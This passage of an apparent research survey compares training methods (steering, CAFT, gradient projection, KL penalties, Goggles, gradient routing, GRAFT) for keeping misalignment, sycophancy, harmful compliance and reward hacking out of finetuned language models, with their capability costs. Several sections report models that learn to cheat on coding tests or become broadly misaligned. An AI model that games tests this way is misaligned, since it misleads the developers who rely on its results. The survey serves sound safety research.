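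This differs partly from inoculation prompting, which Grant and colleagues tested on the same data. Inoculation prompts lowered the loss, as the usual explanation predicts, and brought the gradient along the persona vector close to zero. Steering lowered the loss only at strengths up to about 1, yet it protected the model better at higher strengths, where the loss was above its normal level. These results are consistent because the loss is lowest where the added vector matches the shift that the data favour, and beyond that point the gradient opposes the added vector.

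Steering also did more against a trait the model already had. Grant and colleagues took a model that was already evil and finetuned it on more malicious answers. Its score was 61 points lower with steering than without, whereas inoculation with a mixture of three prompts made a difference of less than one point. (A single fixed prompt worked somewhat better on a moderately evil model, but still much less well than steering.)

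Preventative steering pushes a model away from a trait even when the data don't teach that trait. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) steered a model while finetuning it on correct medical answers. Its scores for sycophancy and hallucination fell from their ordinary levels to about zero. That is welcome for these traits, but steering could remove too much of a trait that is sometimes useful.

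A persona vector can also affect behaviour that its name doesn't suggest. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, finetuned three models on data that taught hallucination. Steering against hallucination left the hallucination score at 70% or more in every model, but attempts to get harmful answers succeeded much less often. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, their success rate fell from 72% to 4%. Finetuning on this data had made the models much less likely to refuse, so the steering may mostly have counteracted that damage. Steering against sycophancy raised the success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 8% to 12% on one benchmark, though another benchmark showed a slight improvement. Each result comes from a single run.

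Grant and colleagues also found that steering barely prevented hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while Chen and Arditi used steering to suppress hallucination to its original level in the same model when teaching it new facts. The studies differed in both training data and steering method. Chen and Arditi added vectors at every layer, while the other two groups added them at only one.

### Why removing and adding can both help

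Chen, Arditi and colleagues suggested that CAFT sometimes works because it is a form of preventative steering. Setting an activation's component along a direction to zero can move it away from its usual value. For example, if the original model's component along an "evil" direction v is usually −2, setting it to zero has the same effect on the next layer as adding 2v.

Casademunt and colleagues tested this explanation in a follow-up on Qwen and Mistral by separating CAFT's two effects. One variant removed the component in the forward pass but let the full gradient through, which makes it similar to steering. The other left the forward pass unchanged and removed the component only from the gradient.

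On one of the two models, the forward-only variant was almost as good as full CAFT. On the other, it didn't reduce misalignment at all, but the gradient-only variant recovered most of CAFT's benefit. So the steering explanation may be right for the first model but can't be right for the second, where CAFT works mainly by preventing the model from learning along the chosen directions. Nobody has explained why the models differ. A simple test of the steering explanation would be to remove the directions from the original model, without any training, and see whether its answers become more misaligned, as the explanation predicts.

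Experiments by Grant and colleagues complicate this. They trained on malicious answers for one epoch, without steering, and changed the gradient's component along the evil vector at every layer.

| Change to the gradient along the evil vector | Evil score |
|---|---|
| None | 90.0 |
| Removed | 89.6 |
| Forced to point away from the trait | 0.5 |
| Forced to point towards the trait | 96.1 |

Removing the component did almost nothing here, although a similar change accounted for most of CAFT's effect on one model. The training data may explain the difference. A model can't predict openly malicious answers well without becoming more malicious in some way, so if one direction is blocked, training is likely to use others. A model can learn to write insecure code without becoming generally malicious, so blocking a few directions may be enough to make that narrow solution easier to learn. The directions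 also came from different procedures, and CAFT removed several.

Forcing the gradient is not a practical alternative to steering. When Grant and colleagues did it for more than one epoch, the activations kept moving further along the vector and the model became incoherent. With steering, the push weakens as the model adjusts.

The two methods also differ in which directions they can use. Blocking the gradient helps only for directions that finetuning would otherwise have changed. Steering might work with any direction that produces similar behaviour, because once the added vector produces the behaviour, the model needs to change less along other directions to produce it.

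### Projecting out a conflict with safety

Gradient projection works on the gradient of the parameters, and it starts from behaviour the developer wants to keep. The developer computes the gradient g of the ordinary finetuning loss and the gradient s of a loss on trusted examples, such as refusals of harmful requests. If g·s is negative, a step that improves the task will make the model worse on the trusted examples. The developer then replaces g with

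g′ = g − (g·s / s·s)s

and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

In the GRADE example, g = (4, 2) and s = (1, −3), so g·s = −2, s·s = 10, and g′ = (4, 2) + 0.2 × (1, −3) = (4.2, 1.4). A plain step of size 0.1 would lower the task loss by about 2.0 and raise the safety loss by about 0.2. The projected step lowers the task loss by about 1.96 and, to a first approximation, leaves the safety loss unchanged. GRADE might discard this sample, whereas projection keeps nearly all of its reduction in task loss.

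The idea comes from continual learning, where methods such as GEM and GPM protect earlier tasks while a model learns new ones, and from multi-task learning, where tasks that share parameters can conflict. *NeuronGuard* (2026) adapts it by choosing at random which of the two conflicting gradients to project, so that neither objective always takes priority. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reverses the roles and removes from the safety gradient whatever lies along the gradients of several general skills.

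In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested conditional projection for a service that finetunes models on customers' data. The data consisted of 1,000 examples, mostly film reviews to classify as positive or negative, but 5% to 25% were harmful requests with harmful answers. The developer also had 100 trusted examples. At each step, the method projects the customer's gradient if necessary, then adds the safety gradient. On average across the different shares of harmful data, Gemma-3-4B gave unsafe answers to 4.0% of harmful requests with this method, compared with 49.4% after ordinary finetuning. Its accuracy on the reviews was almost the same with both methods.

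It is less clear how much of this comes from the projection. The table shows the results when 20% of the data were harmful.

| Method | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 54.1% |
| Trusted examples mixed into the data | 32.7% |
| Projection, with an ordinary loss on the trusted examples | 11.7% |
| Projection, with a KL loss on the trusted examples | 4.4% |

The KL loss compares the model's predictions with the original model's. The third row suggests that projection helps, but the method in that row also gives the trusted examples more weight than mixing does, because every step includes their gradient at full strength. The most useful comparison would be the KL loss without projection, but the main experiments don't include it.

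The measured conflict was also small. The cosine between the two gradients, which is −1 when they are exactly opposed, was −0.05 with 25% harmful data and −0.16 with all harmful data. Projection reduces the estimated progress on the customer's data by a fraction equal to the square of the cosine, which is less than 3% even when all the data are harmful. This helps explain why accuracy hardly changed. It also means that most of the gradient from the harmful examples still reaches the model, and that the protection covers only what the trusted examples measure.

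Finetuning can damage safety even when the data doesn't clearly conflict with it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, finetuned all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 randomly chosen harmless examples, and the success rate of attacks rose from 6% to 76%. The rate was still 53% when they instead chose the 100 examples whose gradients were least like those of harmful data, and 67% when they used a second method of choosing low-conflict examples.

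This doesn't test projection directly. Projection checks for conflict at every step, so it could detect a conflict that develops later. But Yi and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.02 on purely harmless data, so their rule would usually leave gradients from such data unchanged. Any protection would then have to come from the added safety gradient.

### The KL penalty and the trade-off curve

A KL loss can also be used by itself, as a penalty:

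loss = loss on the task + λ × KL divergence from the original model

The two models are identical at the start of finetuning, so the penalty and its gradient are zero. The penalty starts to pull the finetuned model back only as that model drifts from the original.

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared this penalty with six other methods. They wanted a model to learn a task without a harmful side effect, using a small amount of anchor data that showed good behaviour (alignment data). They varied each method's strength where possible and plotted task performance against alignment on other questions to get a trade-off curve. A better method gives more alignment for the same task performance.

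In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B learned to give harmful medical advice, and the researchers used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to try to keep it aligned on other subjects. Mixing these examples into the training data slightly lowered general alignment. Giving them more weight helped, but the model then learned the medical task less well. The KL penalty on the alignment data and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers, gave the best trade-offs. Both did better than gradient projection and Safe LoRA, which projects the LoRA's weights onto directions associated with earlier safety training.

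The second experiment used Gemma-2b-it and problems about greatest common divisors. In the training data, every answer a user proposed was correct, and the assistant confirmed it. The model got better at maths but also began to confirm wrong answers. The alignment data showed an assistant correcting users about capital cities. Gradient projection had the best position on the plot, where it appears as a single point because it has no adjustable strength. The KL penalty also did well. Results varied a lot across the six training runs for each method, so the ranking is uncertain.

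The KL penalty probably makes better use of a few examples because it compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, while ordinary training uses only the token in the text. Under ordinary training, a model can also memorise 300 good answers without keeping the general behaviour behind them. With the penalty, the model matches the target at the start, so it has nothing to memorise. Yi and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation, since with only 10 trusted examples their method left 4.6% of answers unsafe with the KL loss and 31.5% with an ordinary loss.

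However, the penalty can't make up for alignment data on the wrong subject. In the maths experiment, only corrections about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on questions about that topic, while corrections about capital cities were too unrelated to prevent it.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, applied the KL penalty to the finetuning data instead. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after finetuning on harmful medical advice. As in the previous study, the aim is a model that gives few misaligned answers to general questions but many to medical ones, since the medical answers show whether it learned its task.

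| Method | Misaligned answers, general | Misaligned answers, medical |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| KL penalty on the finetuning data | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| Preventative steering | 0.2% | 29.7% |
| Inoculation prompting | 9.8% | 52.5% |
| Random ordinary data mixed in | 4.4% | 52.0% |
| Selected ordinary data mixed in | 1.5% | 52.4% |

This form of the penalty limits how much the model can change its behavior on the texts it is supposed to learn from. In another test, the model had to learn arithmetic with the meanings of the symbols swapped. It solved almost none of these problems with the penalty, while ordinary finetuning reached 30% to 38%. A penalty on separate alignment data should interfere less with such a task, because it does not penalize changes in the model's answers to the task itself.

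Mixing in data worked much better here than in Azarbal and colleagues' experiment. Kaczér and colleagues added only 5% extra data, but drew it from a broad collection of instructions. For the best result, they selected examples that misaligned models predicted much less accurately than the aligned model did, and left out refusals. Azarbal and colleagues also got better results from a more diverse set of alignment data. So mixing can be adequate, but how well it works depends heavily on which examples the developer adds.

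The rankings warrant some caution. Kaczér and colleagues recommend their own way of selecting data, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that their own penalty worked better than the KL penalty, inoculation prompting and preventative steering. Azarbal and colleagues were not promoting a new method, but they tested small models on only two tasks.

### What the developer has to know in advance

The methods differ most in what they require before training begins.

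| Method | What the developer needs | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| CAFT | Directions that finetuning would use, usually from a trial run, and an interpretation of them | The same concept in other directions |
| Preventative steering | A named trait that the model can show when prompted | Traits that nobody thought to name |
| Gradient projection | Trusted examples of the behaviour to protect | Behaviour unlike the examples, and gradual drift |
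| KL penalty on alignment data | Suitable prompts and an original model that responds well to them | Behaviour unlike the prompts |
| KL penalty on the finetuning data | An original model that already behaves well | Little, but it also blocks wanted changes |

CAFT requires the most work, because someone has to examine the directions and decide which are unwanted. But it can reveal a concept the developer hadn't thought of, if that concept appears in the trial run. Projection and the KL penalties require the developer to know only what the model should continue to do, not what might go wrong. However, a KL penalty keeps the model close to the original, so it also preserves the original's faults. Preventative steering is more suitable for a bad habit that was present before finetuning, provided the developer has noticed the habit and can extract a direction for it.

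## Do capabilities survive?

A method that keeps unwanted content out of a model is of little use if it also ruins the model. A ruined model can even look like a success, because it no longer repeats the unwanted content either. The evidence on this bears on four separate questions:

- Does the model keep its general knowledge?
- Does it keep true facts that lie close to the suppressed content?
- Does it learn the skill that the training was meant to teach?
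- How much extra training does the method need?

A method can do well on one of these and badly on another, and most studies measure only one or two.

### General knowledge after Goggles

Penman gave his models two general tests, TruthfulQA and the Diamond set of GPQA. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that check whether a model repeats common misconceptions. GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult science questions with four options each. Every finetuned model in the table was finetuned on the Sheeran documents.

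| Model | TruthfulQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Goggles, either frame | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Plain documents | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Labelled documents | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| In-context distillation | 0.68 | 0.52 |

The Goggles models match the original on TruthfulQA and score three points higher on GPQA, so Penman concludes that the method preserves capability. The strength of this evidence depends on how small a loss the tests could have detected.

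If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the random error in its score is about

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.45 and n = 198, the standard error of one model's score is 0.035. Comparing two models combines the error of both, so the standard error of the difference is √2 × 0.035, or 0.05. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 10 points. In an unpaired comparison, a smaller drop can't be distinguished from noise, and a true drop of 10 points would exceed the margin only about half the time. The true effect of Goggles on GPQA could plausibly be anything from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 13. A developer would need about 2,100 questions to detect a loss of 3 points.

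TruthfulQA has more questions, so its margin is about 4.4 points. Comparing the models question by question could make both tests more sensitive, since every model answered the same questions. For example, if two models differed on a fifth of the GPQA questions (one right, the other wrong), the margin would shrink from 10 points to about 6. Penman gives only overall scores, which aren't enough for this calculation.

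He describes all the results as within the noise. That seems right for Goggles, but the model trained on labelled documents scores 7 points below the original on TruthfulQA, a drop that chance would not easily explain. Finetuning itself may have caused part of the drop, because training on plain documents also lowered the score somewhat, and the 4-point difference between plain and labelled documents is within the margin of error. Still, the only clear loss in the table is for labelling. There is no comparable figure for filtering, which here would have meant training on the anchor data alone.

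The choice of tests may also favour Goggles a little. A model that has learned to treat some claims as false might be more likely to reject common misconceptions, which could offset a loss of knowledge in its TruthfulQA score. The editors' training also included about 1,500 unrelated questions on which the student had to stay close to the original model. Two thirds of these came from collections of short factual questions, so factual question answering is one of the abilities Goggles was trained most to preserve. Neither benchmark covers programming, long documents or following complicated instructions, and Penman did not run either on the dentist models.

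### Weight growth and a collapse

Two other results give more reason for concern than the benchmark scores. The first is the size of the matrices B·A that LoRA adds to the model. Their spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch an input, averaged 43 after training through Goggles, compared with 3.5 after ordinary finetuning on the same documents.

Penman found a simple repair. After every optimiser step, the software checks each module's norm. If the norm is above 3.35, the software multiplies both A and B by

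√(3.35 / norm)

For example, a norm of 13.4 gives a factor of 0.5. Halving both matrices quarters their product, which brings the norm back to 3.35. With this clipping, the fiction frame scored 0.98 on the Sheeran claims and 0.78 on the dentist, at least as high as without it. Its two benchmark scores were 0.70 and 0.45. Penman recommends making the clipping a standard part of the method.

The large weights apparently aren't needed for the frame, and they did no visible harm to these benchmarks after 656 steps. They could still matter in a longer run, or for inputs unlike the test questions, because a large update can sharply change the model's behaviour on any input that activates it. Penman did not report the clipped version's results on the novelists and mixed entities, so we can be less sure that clipping is harmless in short runs.

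The version whose editors had trained only on 20-step runs collapsed to 0.12 on TruthfulQA and 0.04 on GPQA. Guessing would give about 0.25 on GPQA, so this model had probably stopped giving usable answers. It still scored 0.72 on the dentist claims, close to the complete version's 0.76, which suggests that a developer can't rely on the framing score to reveal this kind of damage. The complete version avoided the collapse at 656 steps, but nobody has shown how it behaves at several thousand.

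### General knowledge after steering and routing

Preventative steering was tested on a larger benchmark, MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Chen and Arditi recommended steering partly because it preserved accuracy on this test. Tang and colleagues checked this on three models at a range of steering strengths. Accuracy was 69.6–70.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 58.0–62.9% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 74.7–76.2% for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. For any one model and trait, accuracy varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as the strength changed, and the answers stayed coherent.

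The range for Llama is wider because it combines two sets of models, one finetuned on sycophantic answers and one on hallucinated ones. The choice of training data therefore seems to have affected Llama's general knowledge more than steering did. Each baseline is a finetuned model without steering, so these figures measure the capability lost to steering and exclude any lost to finetuning.

A model's other behaviour could change even when its accuracy stayed stable. Steering against sycophancy raised the larger Qwen model's compliance with unsafe requests on one benchmark from 42% to 59%, while its MMLU score barely changed.

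For routing in pretraining, the researchers measured general knowledge by how well the models predict text. Shilov and colleagues convert the loss into a compute penalty. They trained ordinary models of four sizes on Wikipedia and fitted a curve of the form

loss = α × compute^(−β)

This curve shows how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach the masked model's loss. The table lists the difference between that amount and the full training budget.

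| Method | General subjects | Medicine, chemistry and environment |
|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 5% or 6% less | 38% less |
| Weak filter | 10% more | 7% less |
| Strict filter | 15% more | 67% less |

The paper gives both figures for masking on general subjects. The filtered models did better than the ordinary model because all the models trained for the same number of steps, and the filtered ones used the steps saved on biology to train on more text about other subjects. A developer who chooses masking over the weak filter therefore gives up general knowledge equivalent to around 15% of the training budget, which is more than the 6% figure.

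Masking also left the model worse at English than filtering did in the experiment with English and Spanish stories. When the classifier missed 1% of the Spanish, the masked model's final loss on English was about what the filtered model had reached after 80% of its training. The original form of gradient routing did far worse. On Wikipedia, its final loss was roughly what the weakly filtered model had reached after 20% of training.

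GRAM came closer to matching filtering. In Roland and colleagues' experiment with children's stories, its compute ratio on general topics was 0.94, against 0.96 for filtering, and the margins of error overlap. A general model with a separately finetuned LoRA for each topic reached only 0.84. GRAM's ratio fell to about 0.88 when the removable topics made up a fifth of the training text, but it stayed there as the number of modules rose from 4 to 20. In the 800-million-parameter models, GRAM and filtering differed little on general text.

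### Why loss is weaker evidence than task scores

A language model's loss is an average over many tokens, most of which have little to do with whether it can complete a task. Suppose a model has to write a 100-token program in which every token must be right. If it gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, it succeeds 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), but if that probability falls to 0.98, it succeeds only 13% of the time. The loss on the program rises by only 0.01 per token, which would be easy to miss in an average over a large collection of text.

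The error can also go the other way, since a model might predict the style of encyclopedia articles slightly less well and still answer every question about them. Roland and colleagues note that loss strongly predicts performance on tasks but may not capture it fully. The prediction may also be less reliable for a model with deleted parameters, because deletion can damage particular abilities in a way that a slightly shorter training run would not.

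Shilov and colleagues had little choice, because their models were too small to give meaningful results on tests of dangerous knowledge. But the lack of exams makes the small penalties for masking and GRAM less informative than they look beside exam scores. The token-filtering experiments described earlier did include exams, and the filtered models' scores on non-medical subjects did not drop noticeably.

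### True facts near the suppressed content

General benchmarks contain few questions about facts closely related to a suppressed claim, where damage is most likely. After the 20-step runs, Penman therefore asked his models about real facts related to the invented novelists and other entities. The drift in their answers was 0.003 after plain finetuning, 0.007 with the fiction frame and 0.033 with the Redwood frame. He doesn't define the scale, but if it is the share of answers that got worse, the Redwood figure is about one answer in 30.

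The Redwood frame affected only questions about whether something was real, on which the model scored 0.95, while it still scored 1.00 on general knowledge. Penman attributes this to the frame being a claim about the document rather than the event, so it spreads more easily to other things the document mentions. The fiction frame's drift is too close to that of plain finetuning to indicate any damage.

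However, these runs were short, and the model already knew the facts before finetuning. A harder case is a false article that contains a true fact new to the model. The developer would want the model to learn that fact as true, but the editors might frame it as fiction along with the rest. Filtering has the same problem because it would remove the fact, and so do labels that mark the whole document as false. Penman gives no drift figure for labelled documents.

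In the Wikipedia experiment, the methods harmed performance on neighbouring subjects much more than on general ones. Even the weak filter, which removed only biology articles, left the model 7% behind on medicine, chemistry and the environment, because knowledge of biology helps a model predict text on those subjects. Masking left it 38% behind. Some of that gap may be unavoidable, since medical articles contain biology that the developer wants the model not to learn. But loss on whole articles doesn't separate this biology from useful medical knowledge, so it is hard to say how much of the 38% comes from useful knowledge the model lacks. The strict filter's 67% is easier to interpret, because that filter removed the medical articles themselves.

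### The skill that training should teach

A model can keep everything it knew and still fail to learn what the developer wanted. Tests of these methods often miss this failure, because any intervention that prevents learning also prevents the unwanted behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues therefore included harmless training tasks in their experiments.

GRAFT has the most direct evidence. In the Countdown-Code experiment, Ward and colleagues measured how often each model solved arithmetic puzzles in a version of the task that offered no chance to cheat. After removal of the forget adapter, the GRAFT model solved about 16 percentage points more than the model had before reinforcement learning. (An appendix gives task performance of 79.2% and 60.2%, a gap of 19 points, without saying exactly how it was measured.)

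This put GRAFT level with the best of the other methods, including GRAFT without routing. Inoculation prompting and preventative steering solved fewer puzzles, and training only on the anchor tasks improved the solve rate slightly. Without any intervention, two of three runs collapsed, and the average solve rate ended far below where it started. When only half of the training tasks allowed cheating, all the methods solved about the same number of puzzles. GRAFT's advantage over some methods may therefore depend on cheating being so easy that the model gets little practice at solving tasks honestly.

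The researchers also tested the same models on two sets of programming problems. The HumanEval column gives the share of solutions that pass every test, and the LeetCode column gives the average share of hidden tests passed.

| Model | HumanEval | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.5% | 28.7% |
| No intervention | 44.6% | 19.5% |
| Penalty on flagged attempts | 70.7% | 25.5% |
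| Inoculation prompting | 61.1% | 26.3% |
| Preventative steering | 36.3% | 19.0% |
| Anchor tasks only | 75.1% | 46.4% |
| GRAFT without routing | 72.5% | 29.0% |
| GRAFT, forget adapter on | 67.0% | 27.2% |
| GRAFT, forget adapter removed | 68.9% | 31.3% |

GRAFT improved on the starting model in both, whereas preventative steering did considerably worse than it. Training without any intervention did similar damage, so steering may not be the cause. Several baselines also varied a lot between their three runs. For example, the standard error for the penalty on HumanEval is almost 8 points.

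GRAFT's gains here may come mostly from its anchor data, a set of LeetCode problems, because training on these alone gave much better results on both tests. The puzzles are therefore better evidence that GRAFT lets a model learn from tasks that also reward cheating.

#### Skill lost with the removed adapter

Unflagged attempts train both adapters, so the forget adapter can learn useful skills along with cheating, and the model loses those skills when the developer removes the adapter. Removal slightly raised both scores in the table, but the gain from less cheating could hide a loss of skill. With the forget adapter on, the model often cheated on these problems, and an honest attempt is more likely to pass the hidden tests than a cheating one.

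The loss in task performance is easier to see where the forget adapter caused little extra cheating. Ward and colleagues found four such variants of the programming prompts, and removing the adapter lowered performance on them by 3 to 7 points.

Anchor updates reduce the problem by training the model without the forget adapter. They made no significant difference in Countdown-Code, where the model scored 77.8% without them. But in the six toy tasks, leaving them out reduced performance to near zero in two tasks and below the starting model in a third. Ward and colleagues suspect that anchors would also become critical in Countdown-Code with longer training.

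Even with anchors, a model trained with GRAFT often learned the toy tasks less well than one trained with a penalty on flagged attempts. But the penalty left more undetected cheating, so the choice depends on whether the developer worries more about lost skill or hidden misbehaviour.

In the supervised experiment with coding records, the GRAFT model produced as many correct solutions as the perfectly filtered model when the prompt encouraged cheating. With ordinary prompts, GRAFT without routing solved more tasks than GRAFT. Both comparisons are rough, because there were only 99 tasks and one training run per method. The first is less certain because the models attempted each task only once, compared with four times with ordinary prompts. For example, with one attempt per task, two models that each solve about 30% of the tasks could differ by up to 13 percentage points by chance.

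#### Concept ablation, steering and the choice of task

CAFT raised accuracy on the tasks with a misleading cue, in some cases from near 0% to near 100%. Models trained with it could still write insecure code but were much less misaligned.

*Inoculation Adapters* gives a reason to discount the second result. Writing insecure code is a narrow skill and emergent misalignment is a broad trait, so a method that limits all generalisation will look good on this test. Developers usually want the skill to carry over to new situations. The paper therefore pairs an unwanted trait with a wanted one that should also generalise. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The goal was a model that answered in French on any subject without becoming misaligned.

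Across nine such experiments, CAFT gave a worse balance between the two traits than inoculation prompting or preventative steering, and a KL penalty gave the worst. The basic inoculation adapter strongly suppressed the unwanted trait but kept less of the wanted one than prompting or steering did. The version with gates on both LoRAs kept about as much of the wanted trait as ordinary finetuning. These results are averages of rescaled scores with wide margins of error, and the ranking of the methods varied between experiments.

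They still show that methods that suppress more of the unwanted trait often keep less of the wanted one. The study by Tang and colleagues can't test this for steering because its training data taught only unwanted traits.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* points out that when good and bad behaviour occur in the same examples, filtering out those examples also removes useful training and may leave only a small clean set. In GRAFT's experiment, for example, perfect filtering discards half of the coding records. Inoculation prompting keeps every example, but in the programming tests the model performed about as well after training as before.

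#### Keeping the removable subject for some users

In pretraining, a developer may want the removable part to work well too, so that trusted users can have the full model. But even with its forget parameters in place, Shilov and colleagues' main Wikipedia model was 85% behind an ordinary model on biology, measured in compute. Because of masking, the biology articles had trained only the forget part of the network, which was too small to make up for the lost training elsewhere.

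Before removal, a variant with more forget parameters and fewer masks was only 30% behind the ordinary model on biology and 3% behind on neighbouring subjects, and it did 1% better on general ones. After removal, it was 88% behind on biology, compared with 99% for the main version and 95% for the weak filter. Looser masking therefore made the full model much more useful but weakened removal.

### Training cost

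Most of these methods need only modest extra computation, but Goggles needs a lot before its first use. Training the editors for one frame took 12 hours on 16 H100 GPUs, or about 190 GPU-hours. Around 15% of that went on evaluation during training, which a developer could skip. By comparison, Ward and colleagues finetuned their 32-billion-parameter model in 4 hours on eight H200 GPUs, or 32 GPU-hours. The two jobs differ in hardware and data, but training the editors for an 8-billion-parameter model clearly takes more computation than an ordinary finetuning run. A disclaimer adds only the computation for a few extra tokens per document.

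GRAFT uses about as much compute per attempt as training ordinary adapters with the same number of parameters, and its rewards usually level off after a similar number of steps. In some toy tasks, though, cheating without the forget adapter declined only after the rewards had levelled off, so those runs had to be longer. A simple implementation also needs separate forward passes for samples that follow different routes, but Ward and colleagues avoided most of this overhead with custom software.

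How GRAM compares with filtering depends on how many versions of a model the developer wants. Roland and colleagues used one training run to produce versions with five different combinations of subjects, while filtering needed five runs. They trained GRAM on slightly less data to keep its compute equal to one ordinary run. The four modules add about a quarter to the parameters the developer has to store, although a version with one active module uses much less of that addition. A developer who needs only one version saves no compute by choosing GRAM and would have to adapt a production training system to it. For that developer, a better reason to use GRAM would be that many of the labels are missing.
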